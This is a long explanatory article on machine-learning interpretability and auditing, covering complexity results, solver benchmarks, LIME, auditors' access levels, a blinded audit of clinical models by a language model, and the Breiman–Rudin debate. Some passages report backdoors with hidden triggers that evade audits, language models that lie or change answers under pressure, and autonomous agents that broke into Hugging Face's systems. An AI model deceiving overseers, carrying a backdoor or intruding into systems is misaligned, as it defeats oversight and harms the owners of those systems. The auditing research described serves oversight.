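Explaining a forest is still hard when each tree has only three questions, because the logical problem stays coNP-complete when no clause mentions more than three facts. Bassan and colleagues prove similar results for all five questions in the table and conclude that the voting causes the difficulty, not the size of the models that vote. But voting has this effect only when the trees also let inputs interact. Trees with a single question don't, so their vote count is additive and a computer can check a sufficient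 reason as easily as it can for the loan formula.

### Two linear models and a few large trees

Linear models contain no interactions, but a combination of two can be intractable to explain. Suppose a bank gives applicants 14, 23, 31, 47 and 58 points for five yes-or-no facts. One linear model outputs yes if the total is above 100, and another outputs yes if it is below 100. The bank grants the loan if either model outputs yes, so it refuses only applicants with exactly 100 points.

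To find out whether the bank could ever refuse anyone, we have to check whether any of the five numbers add up to exactly 100. None of the 32 combinations does, although 23, 31 and 47 make 101. With many more numbers, each with many digits, this becomes the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues use it to prove that both sufficient reasons and smallest changes are intractable to compute even with only two linear models. Like the proof for a single model's Shapley values, this one depends on numbers with many digits. If the points are small whole numbers, a computer can easily solve the problem by keeping a list of the totals they can make.

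In a model made of several decision trees, an applicant ends up in one leaf of each tree, so a computer can go through every combination of leaves, discard those that no applicant could reach, and count the trees' votes in each of the rest. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each give a billion combinations, which is manageable. For any fixed number of trees, the work is polynomial in their size, which makes four of the five questions in the table tractable. The fifth, finding the shortest sufficient reason, is NP-complete even for one tree.

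The number of trees has to be very small, however, because it is the exponent in the number of leaf combinations. Ten trees with 1,000 leaves each have 10^30 combinations. Bassan and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no method can remove the number of trees from the exponent altogether.

Some researchers advise developers who care about interpretability to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This is often bad advice when a person has to read the model. A computer can easily explain the predictions of three trees with 1,000 leaves each, but the trees would fill dozens of pages. A boosted model of 500 trees with one split each is also easy for a computer to explain, and a person can read it as one graph per input variable.

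### Neural networks and depth

Explaining a neural network's prediction is at least as hard as explaining the output of a logical formula, because a network can represent any such formula. When inputs are 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 - x) represents "not x", and a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ - (n - 1)) represents "all n inputs are true". Combining several networks by vote doesn't add to this difficulty, since the group is equivalent to one larger network.

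All of these hardness results hold for networks with only a few layers, so the usual complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory, parameterized complexity, which measures how the work grows when one number is kept small, here the number of inputs that may change. They prove that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 layers with respect to the smallest change. The result applies to networks whose weights have few digits, and it depends on the unproved assumption that certain complexity classes are distinct. It gives some support to the common belief that deeper networks are harder to explain, but it does not compare 6 layers with 12.

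### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the free inputs, including combinations that never occur, such as a 19-year-old who has been with the bank for twenty years. A set of inputs that guarantees the prediction for all real applicants can therefore fail because of one impossible applicant. A common remedy is to train a second model to identify realistic inputs, then ignore the rest.

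*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) shows that this remedy can make easy questions hard. If the judge is a neural network, finding the smallest change for a decision tree or a linear model goes from solvable in polynomial time to NP-complete, and finding the shortest sufficient reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both. In the paper's example, a small tree can distinguish images of a 0 from images of a 1, but distinguishing both from all other possible images requires a much more powerful model. The explanation is then about as hard to compute as an explanation of the judge.

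Finding a realistic change that reverses a linear model's decision can become hard even if the judge of what is realistic is also linear. Suppose the model reverses a refusal when an applicant's total reaches 100 points, and the judge rejects any applicant with more than 100 as unrealistic. A realistic change exists only if some change brings the total to exactly 100, and checking for that is the subset-sum problem again. When the model and the judge are both trees, the judge doesn't add this difficulty, because a computer can merge the two into a single tree-like model of manageable size.

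Restricting explanations to realistic inputs makes them more relevant to the people who receive them, so the added computational difficulty matters. Like the other results, though, this one describes the worst case.

### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

All of these separations assume that the complexity classes are different. Nobody has proved even that some problems in NP can't be solved in polynomial time (the P versus NP question). Few researchers expect the assumption to fail, so this is a minor weakness.

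The focus on worst cases matters more in practice, and Barceló and colleagues list it among the limitations of their approach. A class of models counts as hard if no method is fast for every model in it, even if most of them are easy to explain. The forest in the proof has k - 1 trees that ignore the applicant, and a training algorithm is unlikely to produce anything like it. The forest of 21 one-question trees belongs to the same class, and a computer can check a sufficient reason for it just by counting votes. Researchers have to try explaining trained models to learn how hard it is.

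### Solvers on trained models

The usual method frees one input at a time, like the two-run method for monotonic models. After freeing each input, it checks whether any case with the remaining fixed values could get a different prediction, instead of running the model twice. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes this procedure for neural networks. The method takes one check per input and ends with an irreducible reason, so it avoids the harder search for the shortest one.

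Each check is still a coNP problem for forests and networks, so researchers give it to a solver, a program that can rule out large groups of cases without trying each one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how researchers translate different models for these solvers. A random forest becomes a logical formula about paths and votes, and a SAT solver searches for a case that makes the formula true. Boosted trees add up numbers instead of votes, so they need a MaxSAT solver, which also searches for the highest possible total.

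In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) ran solvers on a laptop for 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 inputs. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) converted whole forests into logical circuits. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) explained image classifiers with a verifier, which is a solver made for neural networks. The table measures a network's size by its number of activations, the units that apply an activation function.

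| Model | Size | Task | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 50 trees per class, depth 3 or 4 | One irreducible reason | 1.5 seconds | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Small neural networks | 24 activations | One change with a guarantee | 0.3 seconds | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Random forest | 100 trees, depth 4 | Conversion to a circuit | 7.1 seconds (one forest) | Ji and Darwiche |
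| Network for handwritten digits | 24,600 activations | One reason, for small changes only | 45 minutes | De Palma and colleagues |
| Network for color photographs | 230,000 activations | One reason, for small changes only | 7 hours | De Palma and colleagues |

For boosted trees of this size, the theoretical difficulty has little effect in practice. Half of the reasons took less than about 0.27 seconds to compute, and none reached the five-minute limit. The random forest in the table was the slowest to convert of a dozen that Ji and Darwiche report, and an older method took 3,297 seconds on it. Their method needs a further, more computationally demanding conversion before it can produce explanations, but it can then list all the irreducible reasons for a prediction and all the smallest changes. They say SAT and MaxSAT solvers remain the better choice for the largest forests.

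Ignatiev and colleagues also compute a more useful kind of counterfactual. An ordinary counterfactual describes a single changed case, while theirs also states which other inputs must keep their values for the new prediction to be certain. The bank could tell the refused applicant at (3, 2, 5) that clearing both missed payments while keeping the same income guarantees the loan, however long they have been a customer. For boosted trees, these explanations took an average of 2.1 seconds to compute and listed about two inputs to change and eight to keep. Listing every smallest change was much harder. The computation ran out of time for 428 of the 3,755 predictions, and one of the predictions it finished had 17,697 smallest changes.

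Explanations are harder to compute for large networks. De Palma and colleagues had to limit each check to 60 seconds. They also let each free pixel in the digit images change by at most a quarter of its brightness range, which guarantees much less than a sufficient reason does. When a check ran out of time, the standard method kept the pixel in the explanation. For a network with 230,000 activations, the method took about four hours per digit and returned 452 of the 784 pixels on average, and the verifier had not shown that any of them were necessary.

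Their alternative sets aside the pixels on which the verifier fails and lets them vary in later checks. In about 74 minutes, it found 207 pixels for which the verifier could produce a different prediction and left 249 unresolved. The result is more informative, but 207 pixels are still a lot to interpret.

Other researchers reduce the computation that the checks require. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use approximate bounds on a network's output to discard irrelevant inputs, and report smaller explanations and shorter times than an earlier method on medium and large networks. Their explanations may include unnecessary inputs, so they also estimate how far each explanation could be from a minimal one. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses additive structure to reduce the number of checks to roughly the logarithm of the number of inputs, and each check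 involves a small network with one input. According to the same paper, verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, so for the largest networks, computing explanations remains hard in practice as well as in theory.

### Easy to compute, hard to read

An explanation that is fast to compute may still be too long for people to use. For example, a linear model with 5,001 yes-or-no inputs of equal weight might grant a loan if more than half the answers are yes. If an applicant answers yes to everything, a computer can find a shortest sufficient reason at once, but that reason contains 2,501 inputs. Linear models still do as well as possible at finding shortest sufficient reasons by Barceló and colleagues' definition.

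The small networks that Ignatiev and colleagues tested are a less extreme case. Their irreducible reasons contained about 20 inputs on average, while the datasets averaged 27. A refused applicant given such a reason would learn that most of the application mattered. The boosted trees gave reasons of about nine inputs on the same datasets, a difference that would not be clear from computing time alone.

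Conversely, a model can be easy to describe and hard to compute with. Any clerk could apply the rule "Refuse anyone with exactly 100 points", and any refused applicant could understand it. But with enough facts and long enough numbers, no known method can quickly tell in every case whether changing some of an applicant's answers could lead to a refusal. The definition used by Barceló and colleagues measures how much work a computer may have to do to find an explanation, not how many inputs a person then has to read. They do not present it as the right account of interpretability, since most accounts refer to human understanding and theirs does not.

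## What a tester can learn from inputs and outputs alone

The solvers that compute guaranteed explanations need a model's parameters, which few people outside the company that owns the model ever see. A refused applicant, a journalist or a hospital that rents a model can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. How much they can learn this way depends on how detailed the outputs are, how many queries they can make and what they already know about the model.

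### Query access and the grades above it

A tester with query access, also called black-box access, can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The outputs can be more or less detailed. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) distinguishes auditors who see only a model's decisions from those who also see its probabilities or log-odds.

Suppose a tester knows that the invented bank uses a linear formula but does not know the coefficients. If the bank's website shows scores, the tester can recover the whole formula with four queries. An applicant with zero for every input scores -2, which is the formula's constant term. Raising income, missed payments and years with the bank to 1, one at a time, gives scores of -1.2, -2.5 and -1.98, so the coefficients are 0.8, -0.5 and 0.02.

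If the website shows only "granted" or "refused", each query reveals much less. The refused applicant at (3, 2, 5) could still find the income that would reverse the decision by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. If the threshold is between 0 and 100,000 a year, ten queries narrow it to an interval of about 100. This method relies on the score never falling as income rises. If the score sometimes falls, the applicant could find one threshold and miss another.

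Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe the levels of access above this one:

| Level | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice and the resulting outputs |
| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as probabilities or the values of some neurons |
| White-box | All parameters, intermediate values and slopes, and the ability to retrain the model |
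| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests |

Outside-the-box access can accompany any of the other three kinds of access. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the owner's servers but cannot copy the parameters. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that people sometimes call access to log-odds "white-box", although it reveals no parameters. A report that an auditor had white-box access therefore means little without details of what the auditor saw.

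### The arithmetic of testing

A tester who could try every combination of inputs would know the prediction function completely. Thirty yes-or-no inputs have about 1.07 billion combinations, which would take 12 days to test at 1,000 queries a second. Sixty such inputs would take about 37 million years.

Testers therefore have to sample. If a model fails on a proportion p of cases, the probability that n random tests all succeed is

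$$(1 - p)^n$$

If a model fails on 0.1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 3,000 random tests in a row is about 5%. So after 3,000 random tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. A lender that handles a million applications a year could still be getting 1,000 of them wrong. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need about three million tests without a failure.

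The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose a model wrongly refuses everyone in a group that makes up one applicant in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 applicants has a 74% chance of including nobody from that group. The overall failure rate is low, even though the model fails everyone in the group. A tester who suspected the problem could find it with a few queries about made-up applicants from the group.

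Measuring a rate precisely takes more queries than checking for failures. To estimate a bank's approval rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a tester may need about 9,600 random applicants. Estimating it to within a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin of error. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, prove that this growth is unavoidable when the tester relies on fresh real-world cases and the rate is not close to 0 or 100%.

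They also show that the model's owner can take over much of the work, even if the tester does not trust the owner. This is useful when an expert must judge each output, as when doctors grade a model's medical advice. In the simplest version, the tester picks the cases, the owner reports a grade for each one, and the tester regrades a random few. To shift the average by one percentage point, the owner would have to falsify at least 1% of the grades. Checking 300 grades at random would catch at least one false grade 95% of the time. The tester still has to collect all 9,600 cases but needs to grade only 300. The saving shrinks if the two sides can honestly disagree about a grade.

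Some audits must also compare a rate with a legal limit. Suppose the law allows approval rates for two groups to differ by up to 10 percentage points. Distinguishing a gap of 10.5 points from the limit takes roughly 1,600 times as many queries as distinguishing a gap of 30 points, because the distance from the limit is 40 times smaller and the number of queries grows with the square of that factor. Pitsiorlas and colleagues designed a test that adds one query at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. When a model's gap was close to the limit, the test often ran out of queries before reaching a verdict.

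Seeing probabilities instead of decisions sometimes substantially reduced the number of queries needed, but it helped little near the limit. It also changes what the auditor measures. If a model gives everyone in one group a repayment probability of 0.49 and everyone in another 0.51, the average probabilities differ by only 0.02, but a bank with a cutoff of 0.5 refuses the whole first group and accepts the whole second.

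### Models that agree on every test

Two different models can give the same outputs on every test. The small network that detects when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a default gives the same output as the formula $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ in all four cases where the reports are 0 or 1. A tester who tried all four could not tell which function the black box contained, and would not need to know in order to predict its output in those cases.

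The difference matters once the agencies report probabilities. If both report 0.5, the network gives 1 and the formula gives 0.5. If the two reports are independent, the true probability that exactly one default occurred is 0.5, so the network is badly wrong in a case the four tests did not cover.

Testing more points helps only if the tester can assume something about how the output behaves between them. Suppose the tester knows that changing either report by some amount changes the output by at most that amount. The tester can then conclude from the four corner cases only that the output at (0.5, 0.5) lies between 0 and 1, which is consistent with both functions. A grid of 121 queries, spaced 0.1 apart, would determine the output everywhere to within 0.1. With 20 inputs, a grid with the same spacing would need about 6.7 × 10^20 queries.

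Casper and colleagues state that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave. With some assumptions, a few queries can be enough. The loan formula took only four because the tester knew it was linear. But the tester has to learn that the formula is linear from a source other than the outputs, and the same is true of the monotonicity that the two-run method requires.

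### How LIME turns queries into explanations

Many explanation methods avoid these limits by describing the model only near one case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents the best-known example, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which is designed to work with any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, queries the model on each, and fits a simple surrogate to the outputs.

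For a text, the copies are versions with random words deleted. For an image, they are versions with random patches grayed out. Each copy gets a weight that falls as the copy becomes less similar to the original. LIME then looks for the surrogate g that makes the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the black-box model's output for it, and π(z) is its weight. The surrogate is a linear model limited to a small number of words or patches, such as ten. The user receives these words or patches with a coefficient for each.

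LIME can reveal serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a support vector machine that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME gave large coefficients to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier was partly relying on message headers, so its accuracy would not carry over to other texts about religion.

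LIME's explanation depends on how much the altered copies differ from the original. For an applicant whose two agencies report 0.3 and 0.4, changing each report by at most 0.1 keeps their sum below 1, so the surrogate is exactly $x_1 + x_2$. If LIME instead samples uniformly from all possible pairs of reports and weights them equally, the rising and falling halves of the network's function cancel out. The best linear surrogate is a constant 0.67, with a coefficient of zero for each report.

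This constant is close to the network's true output of 0.7 for the applicant, but it suggests that neither report matters. Each surrogate is the best available for the range of cases it covers, but an applicant who receives only the coefficients cannot tell what that range is.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. If a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear surrogate will describe it well. The altered copies also may not vary the feature that led to the prediction. For example, if a model labels an image "retro" because of its sepia tint, graying out patches will not reveal that.

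### What fidelity scores measure

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black-box model's. A tester can measure it with queries alone, by giving both models the same new cases. A surrogate needs high fidelity to be of any use, but the score is an average, so it can be high even when the two models differ widely on some cases.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on artificial data with two inputs and built surrogates for 50 points where the network was almost undecided. The surrogates were less accurate close to the points they were supposed to explain. The average squared difference between the network's and the surrogate's probabilities was 0.109 very close to a point, compared with 0.054 over its whole neighborhood. Only 4.3% of the test cases were that close, so they had little effect on the overall score. At the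 50 points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by an average of 0.19.

Burger then varied how the altered copies were made when explaining 250 predictions from a random forest trained on census data. Shuffling the values of all the inputs among the copies hardly affected fidelity, but it changed which input had the largest coefficient in 20% of the explanations. Even drawing a second sample by the same method changed the top input in 8% of them. Two surrogates can therefore match a forest's predictions about equally well but assign the largest coefficient to different inputs.

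Many altered copies also describe people who could not exist. In another test on census data, Burger added random noise to five inputs, including capital gains and capital losses, which cannot be negative. About 73% of the copies had an impossible value. Most people have zero for both gains and losses, so noise makes at least one negative three times out of four. Making the noise follow the correlations in the data did not help. Drawing the copies from real records that resembled the case eliminated the problem.

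A very high score can still conceal a serious error that affects few people. Suppose a model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 across applicants. A surrogate matches the model exactly for 99% of them, but is 3 too high for the other 1%, because it has missed a rule that penalizes them. Its R-squared, the share of the model's variation that it reproduces, is

$$1 - \frac{0.01 \times 3^2}{1.5^2} = 0.96$$

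Fidelity also measures how closely a surrogate matches the model, not how well it predicts real outcomes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple surrogates could closely match a neural network and still miss whatever made the network more accurate than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

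### Checking explanations that the owner supplies

A model's explanations often come from its owner, who might be tempted to supply flattering ones. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether users could detect this by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. They treat each explanation as a simple rule and a region around the explained case in which the rule is supposed to hold. To check the rule, users need other cases from the same region.

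Such cases can be extremely rare. With ten independent inputs whose values are evenly spread, a region that covers a fifth of each input's range contains about one applicant in ten million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the check requires more data as the regions get smaller, and they conclude that the check is practically impossible for typical models with many inputs. Their result applies to people who must wait for real cases. A tester with query access can make up cases inside the region, though some may be as unrealistic as Burger's.

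*XAudit* (2022) reports that honest explanations supplied with predictions reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, although the theoretical reduction varied greatly with the type of explanation.

### A blinded audit of 32 clinical models

The most direct way to learn what queries can reveal is to hide known flaws in realistic models and see whether an auditor finds them. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using GPT-6 Astra as the auditor. They relied mainly on queries because, in their earlier study, a language model with a calculator had explained simulated networks equally well with or without the weights.

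The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. Liu and Yang used 25 facts recorded about each patient at the start, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. They trained four types of model on the patients who joined before April 1995: logistic regression, boosted trees, a neural network, and an additive model that also included some pairs of inputs. Each type predicted two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which made eight clean models. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy.

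| Planted flaw | Effect on the model | Runs in which Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Log-odds lowered by 1 for patients who met two or three conditions | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | A known risk factor's effect turned into its opposite | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Log-odds raised or lowered by 1 above some age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

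Flaws of this size would matter in a hospital. If a patient's true risk of death is 40%, lowering the log-odds by 1 makes the model predict about 20%.

Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could run code and get predictions for any patients it made up, but it could not see the model's parameters or the planted flaw. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging its answers before the first run, and a program applied them. They also read the record of Astra's calls to the tool and found no attempt to get around the restrictions. A typical run took 16 minutes.

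Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. This was the weakest of the reversed risk factors, with an original effect of 0.29 on the log-odds. The three runs on each flawed model always agreed, so there are 24 independent cases, not 72, and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

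A script that Liu and Yang wrote for this task also used only queries and found all 24 flaws. The comparison favors the script, because Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, while Astra had to supply its own medical knowledge and search strategy. But Astra was told to look for problems of exactly these three kinds, though not that any flaws had been planted. The study therefore does not show how well Astra would find a kind of flaw it had not been told to look for.

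Astra also wrote a surrogate formula for each model. On the later patients, the surrogates had an average R-squared of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard formula fitted by an analyst. They were least accurate for the neural networks, at 0.941. For the two clean networks, giving Astra the weights raised R-squared only from 0.947 to 0.951. The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the analyst's formula. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a doctor could not read such a long formula at a glance, but a program can use it to check a claim about the model.

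The lists of problems were less reliable. Astra reported 1,132 problems, and Liu and Yang's program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 655, or 60%, failed the check, which required an average effect of at least 0.25 on the log-odds. Liu and Yang then looked more closely at the failures:

| Reports that failed the check | Number |
|---|---|
| Present in the model, but smaller than the threshold | 412 |
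| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Nearly all the reports in the first row described small steps in tree-based models, whose functions consist of steps anyway. Most of the failed reports were therefore accurate but unimportant. However, the program could find no support for about 15% of all the checkable reports.

Astra listed more problems for clean models (17 on average) than for flawed ones (10), so a longer list did not indicate a worse model. When Astra found a planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, and in 11 of those 21 runs the program could not find the first problem listed in the model. A hospital that did not know whether its model was flawed would have to check the reports itself, which it could do with more queries.

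Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra could use the models to discover something new about patients. From the clean models, Astra listed 601 relationships that were not among the established risk factors. Only 68, or 11%, held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A conventional statistical scan of the training data found only 101 relationships, but 28% of them held. After Liu and Yang discarded the relationships that the training data did not support, the rates were similar, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. Queries can faithfully show what a model has learned, but these models had learned both real patterns and noise, and queries cannot separate the two.

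### The dispute over auditors' access

Flaws planted in a model are easier to find when they affect thousands of patients than when they are rare. Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model is not enough for a rigorous audit, mainly because testers have to guess which inputs will cause failures. Testers are likely to miss failures set off by unusual inputs, such as a backdoor that someone planted during training and that responds to a hidden trigger. Even after finding some failures, testers can't use queries to prove that there are no others.

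Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. To estimate how a network's output responds to each of the 784 pixels in a digit image, a tester who can only query the network needs 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each altered pixel. Someone with the parameters can calculate all 784 responses in a single backward pass through the network and use them to adjust the image toward one that causes a failure. Auditors with full access can also retrain a model briefly to see whether it has harmful abilities that its developers have suppressed but not removed.

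A model's internals can also provide a different kind of evidence. An auditor who uses queries to test whether a language model adapts its answers to users' political views can only collect examples. Showing that the model's internal values contain no information about the user's politics would be stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on it. Casper and colleagues concede that such thorough analysis remains difficult for large models. The advantage is clearest for smaller models. Given the parameters of a boosted tree model, a solver can prove that a set of input values guarantees a prediction, which no practical number of queries could do for an arbitrary model with 60 inputs.

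Auditors with only query access also cannot test parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the language model declines or because a separate filter blocks the reply. Auditors can't tell which happened from the output, but only the model's own refusal protects against someone who gets hold of the model without the filter.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask what minimum access auditors need. They consider access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's design without its parameters. Access to any of these can expose bad practice. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emotional reactions five times the weight of a "like", which ended up promoting misinformation. An auditor who had seen that weighting could have questioned it. But the same data, procedure or design can produce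 many different models, so an auditor can't tell from any one of them how the finished model behaves.

Cen and Alur compare query access, which lets a tester choose inputs and see the outputs, to crash-testing a car. Access to the parameters is like also being able to inspect every component. They argue that auditors should always have at least query access. It lets them test situations that have not yet arisen, and they can reuse the same test after the developer changes the type of model. The owner also reveals fewer trade secrets than by sharing the parameters. Cen and Alur go too far in saying the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, since the system or its owner may respond differently to testers than to other users.

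The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that query access is sometimes insufficient, because it doesn't reveal what the developers intended or how to fix a fault. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They differ mainly over what a routine audit should include. Casper and colleagues worry that audits based on queries alone will become the norm and give the public false confidence, while Cen and Alur think that large-scale audits cannot be tailored to the internals of every system.

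Cen and Alur also point out that the rules of an audit can matter as much as the auditor's access to the model. They treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption. If the auditor presumes that a model complies with the law, thirty tests without a failure do not overturn the presumption, although the failure rate could still be 9.5%. The owner has little reason to allow more tests. If the auditor presumes that the model does not comply, the owner has to provide enough evidence of compliance. New York City requires "statistically significant" bias audits of hiring software but does not specify the presumption. Under a presumption of compliance, a fair model could never meet this requirement, because a significant result can only be evidence against the presumption.

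Companies resist deeper access because they fear leaks of trade secrets and private data. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work at the company's offices or through a restricted connection, under confidentiality rules like those that bind financial auditors. Access remains narrow even after serious incidents. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a breach in which autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

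### When access matters more than data

Goyal and colleagues compared the benefit of deeper access to a model with that of more queries or more computing power. For each of three auditing tasks, they trained neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied how many queries a probe could use, how large it was, and whether it saw only the audited model's output, the output plus its log-odds or word probabilities, or all of this plus the model's hidden layers.

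The probe's first task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups. The second was to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. The third was to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. The results for the last two tasks are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Deeper access | More data | Larger probe |
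|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between groups | Reduced the error by 1 to 3 percentage points | Reduced it by 4 to 10 points, except with small probes | Reduced it by 2 to 10 points |
| Substituted responses | Raised the AUC from 0.50 by about 0.19 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helped |
| Lies | First hidden layer added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | Added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 |

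An auditor can estimate the gap between groups from the model's outputs alone, given enough of them, because the gap is a difference between two averages of those outputs. Detecting substituted responses takes more than outputs. Goyal and colleagues chose each substitute to look plausible, so a probe given only decisions could do no better than guess, however many queries it made. The substitutions could be detected from the classifier's internal values, which carry traces of the input that produced them.

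In detecting lies, more data could partly make up for a lack of access to the model's hidden layers. With 3,000 examples but no hidden layers, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with one hidden layer and 100 examples. With that layer and 3,000 examples, they reached 0.98.

The researchers got these figures by training probes on many examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have. The classifiers in the first two tasks were also tiny, with five inputs each. Another method might learn more from the same access, so a poor result does not prove that the information was missing.

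The probes for lies also did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one new kind, in which a model changed its answer under pressure, probes given hidden layers did slightly worse than probes given only the reply and its word probabilities. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra detail made the probes fit peculiarities of the lies they were trained on. An auditor who does not know what kind of failure to look for therefore cannot assume that more access to the model will help.

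## Whether accurate prediction requires a black box

Nobody would need to audit or explain a black box if a readable model predicted equally well. Many researchers believe that readable models are usually less accurate, and that gaining accuracy means giving up readability. Others reply that readable models are often just as accurate, especially for decisions about loans, bail and medical treatment, where explanations matter most.

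### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave the best-known statement of the claim. The paper divides statisticians into two cultures. Data modelers assume that nature produces outcomes by a formula of a known type, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, and use data to estimate its coefficients. Algorithmic modelers treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts new cases well. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and argued for the second:

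1. A model can teach people about the world only if it imitates the world closely, and the best test of this is how well it predicts new cases.
2. Simple, readable functions usually predict less accurately than complex ones.
3. People should therefore choose the most accurate model first and try to understand it afterward.

The first premise answers people who would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a clear picture. If a formula fits badly, Breiman points out, the conclusions people draw from it are about the formula and not about nature. For the second premise, Breiman compared the errors of single decision trees and random forests on ten datasets, including these five:

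| Data | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Types of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, while random forests got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. People could interpret trees in practice. For example, when Breiman showed a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal cases, one of them immediately recognized a slow district.

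The comparison supports a weaker claim than the second premise. It covers only one kind of readable model, trained with a 1984 method that picks each question without accounting for later ones. The gap also ranges from about one percentage point for diabetes to eleven for images of digits.

### Rudin's reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the trade-off a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The argument has four steps:

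1. When the data are tables of meaningful inputs, simple and complex models often differ little in accuracy.
2. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model. If it matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead, so it must be wrong somewhere.
3. People who can't tell where an explanation is wrong can't trust it, or the black box it explains.
4. For high-stakes decisions, developers should therefore train a readable model instead of explaining a black box.

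One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a secret program used in American courts that has more than 130 inputs. A machine learning program found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three earlier offenses. Models with fewer inputs also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

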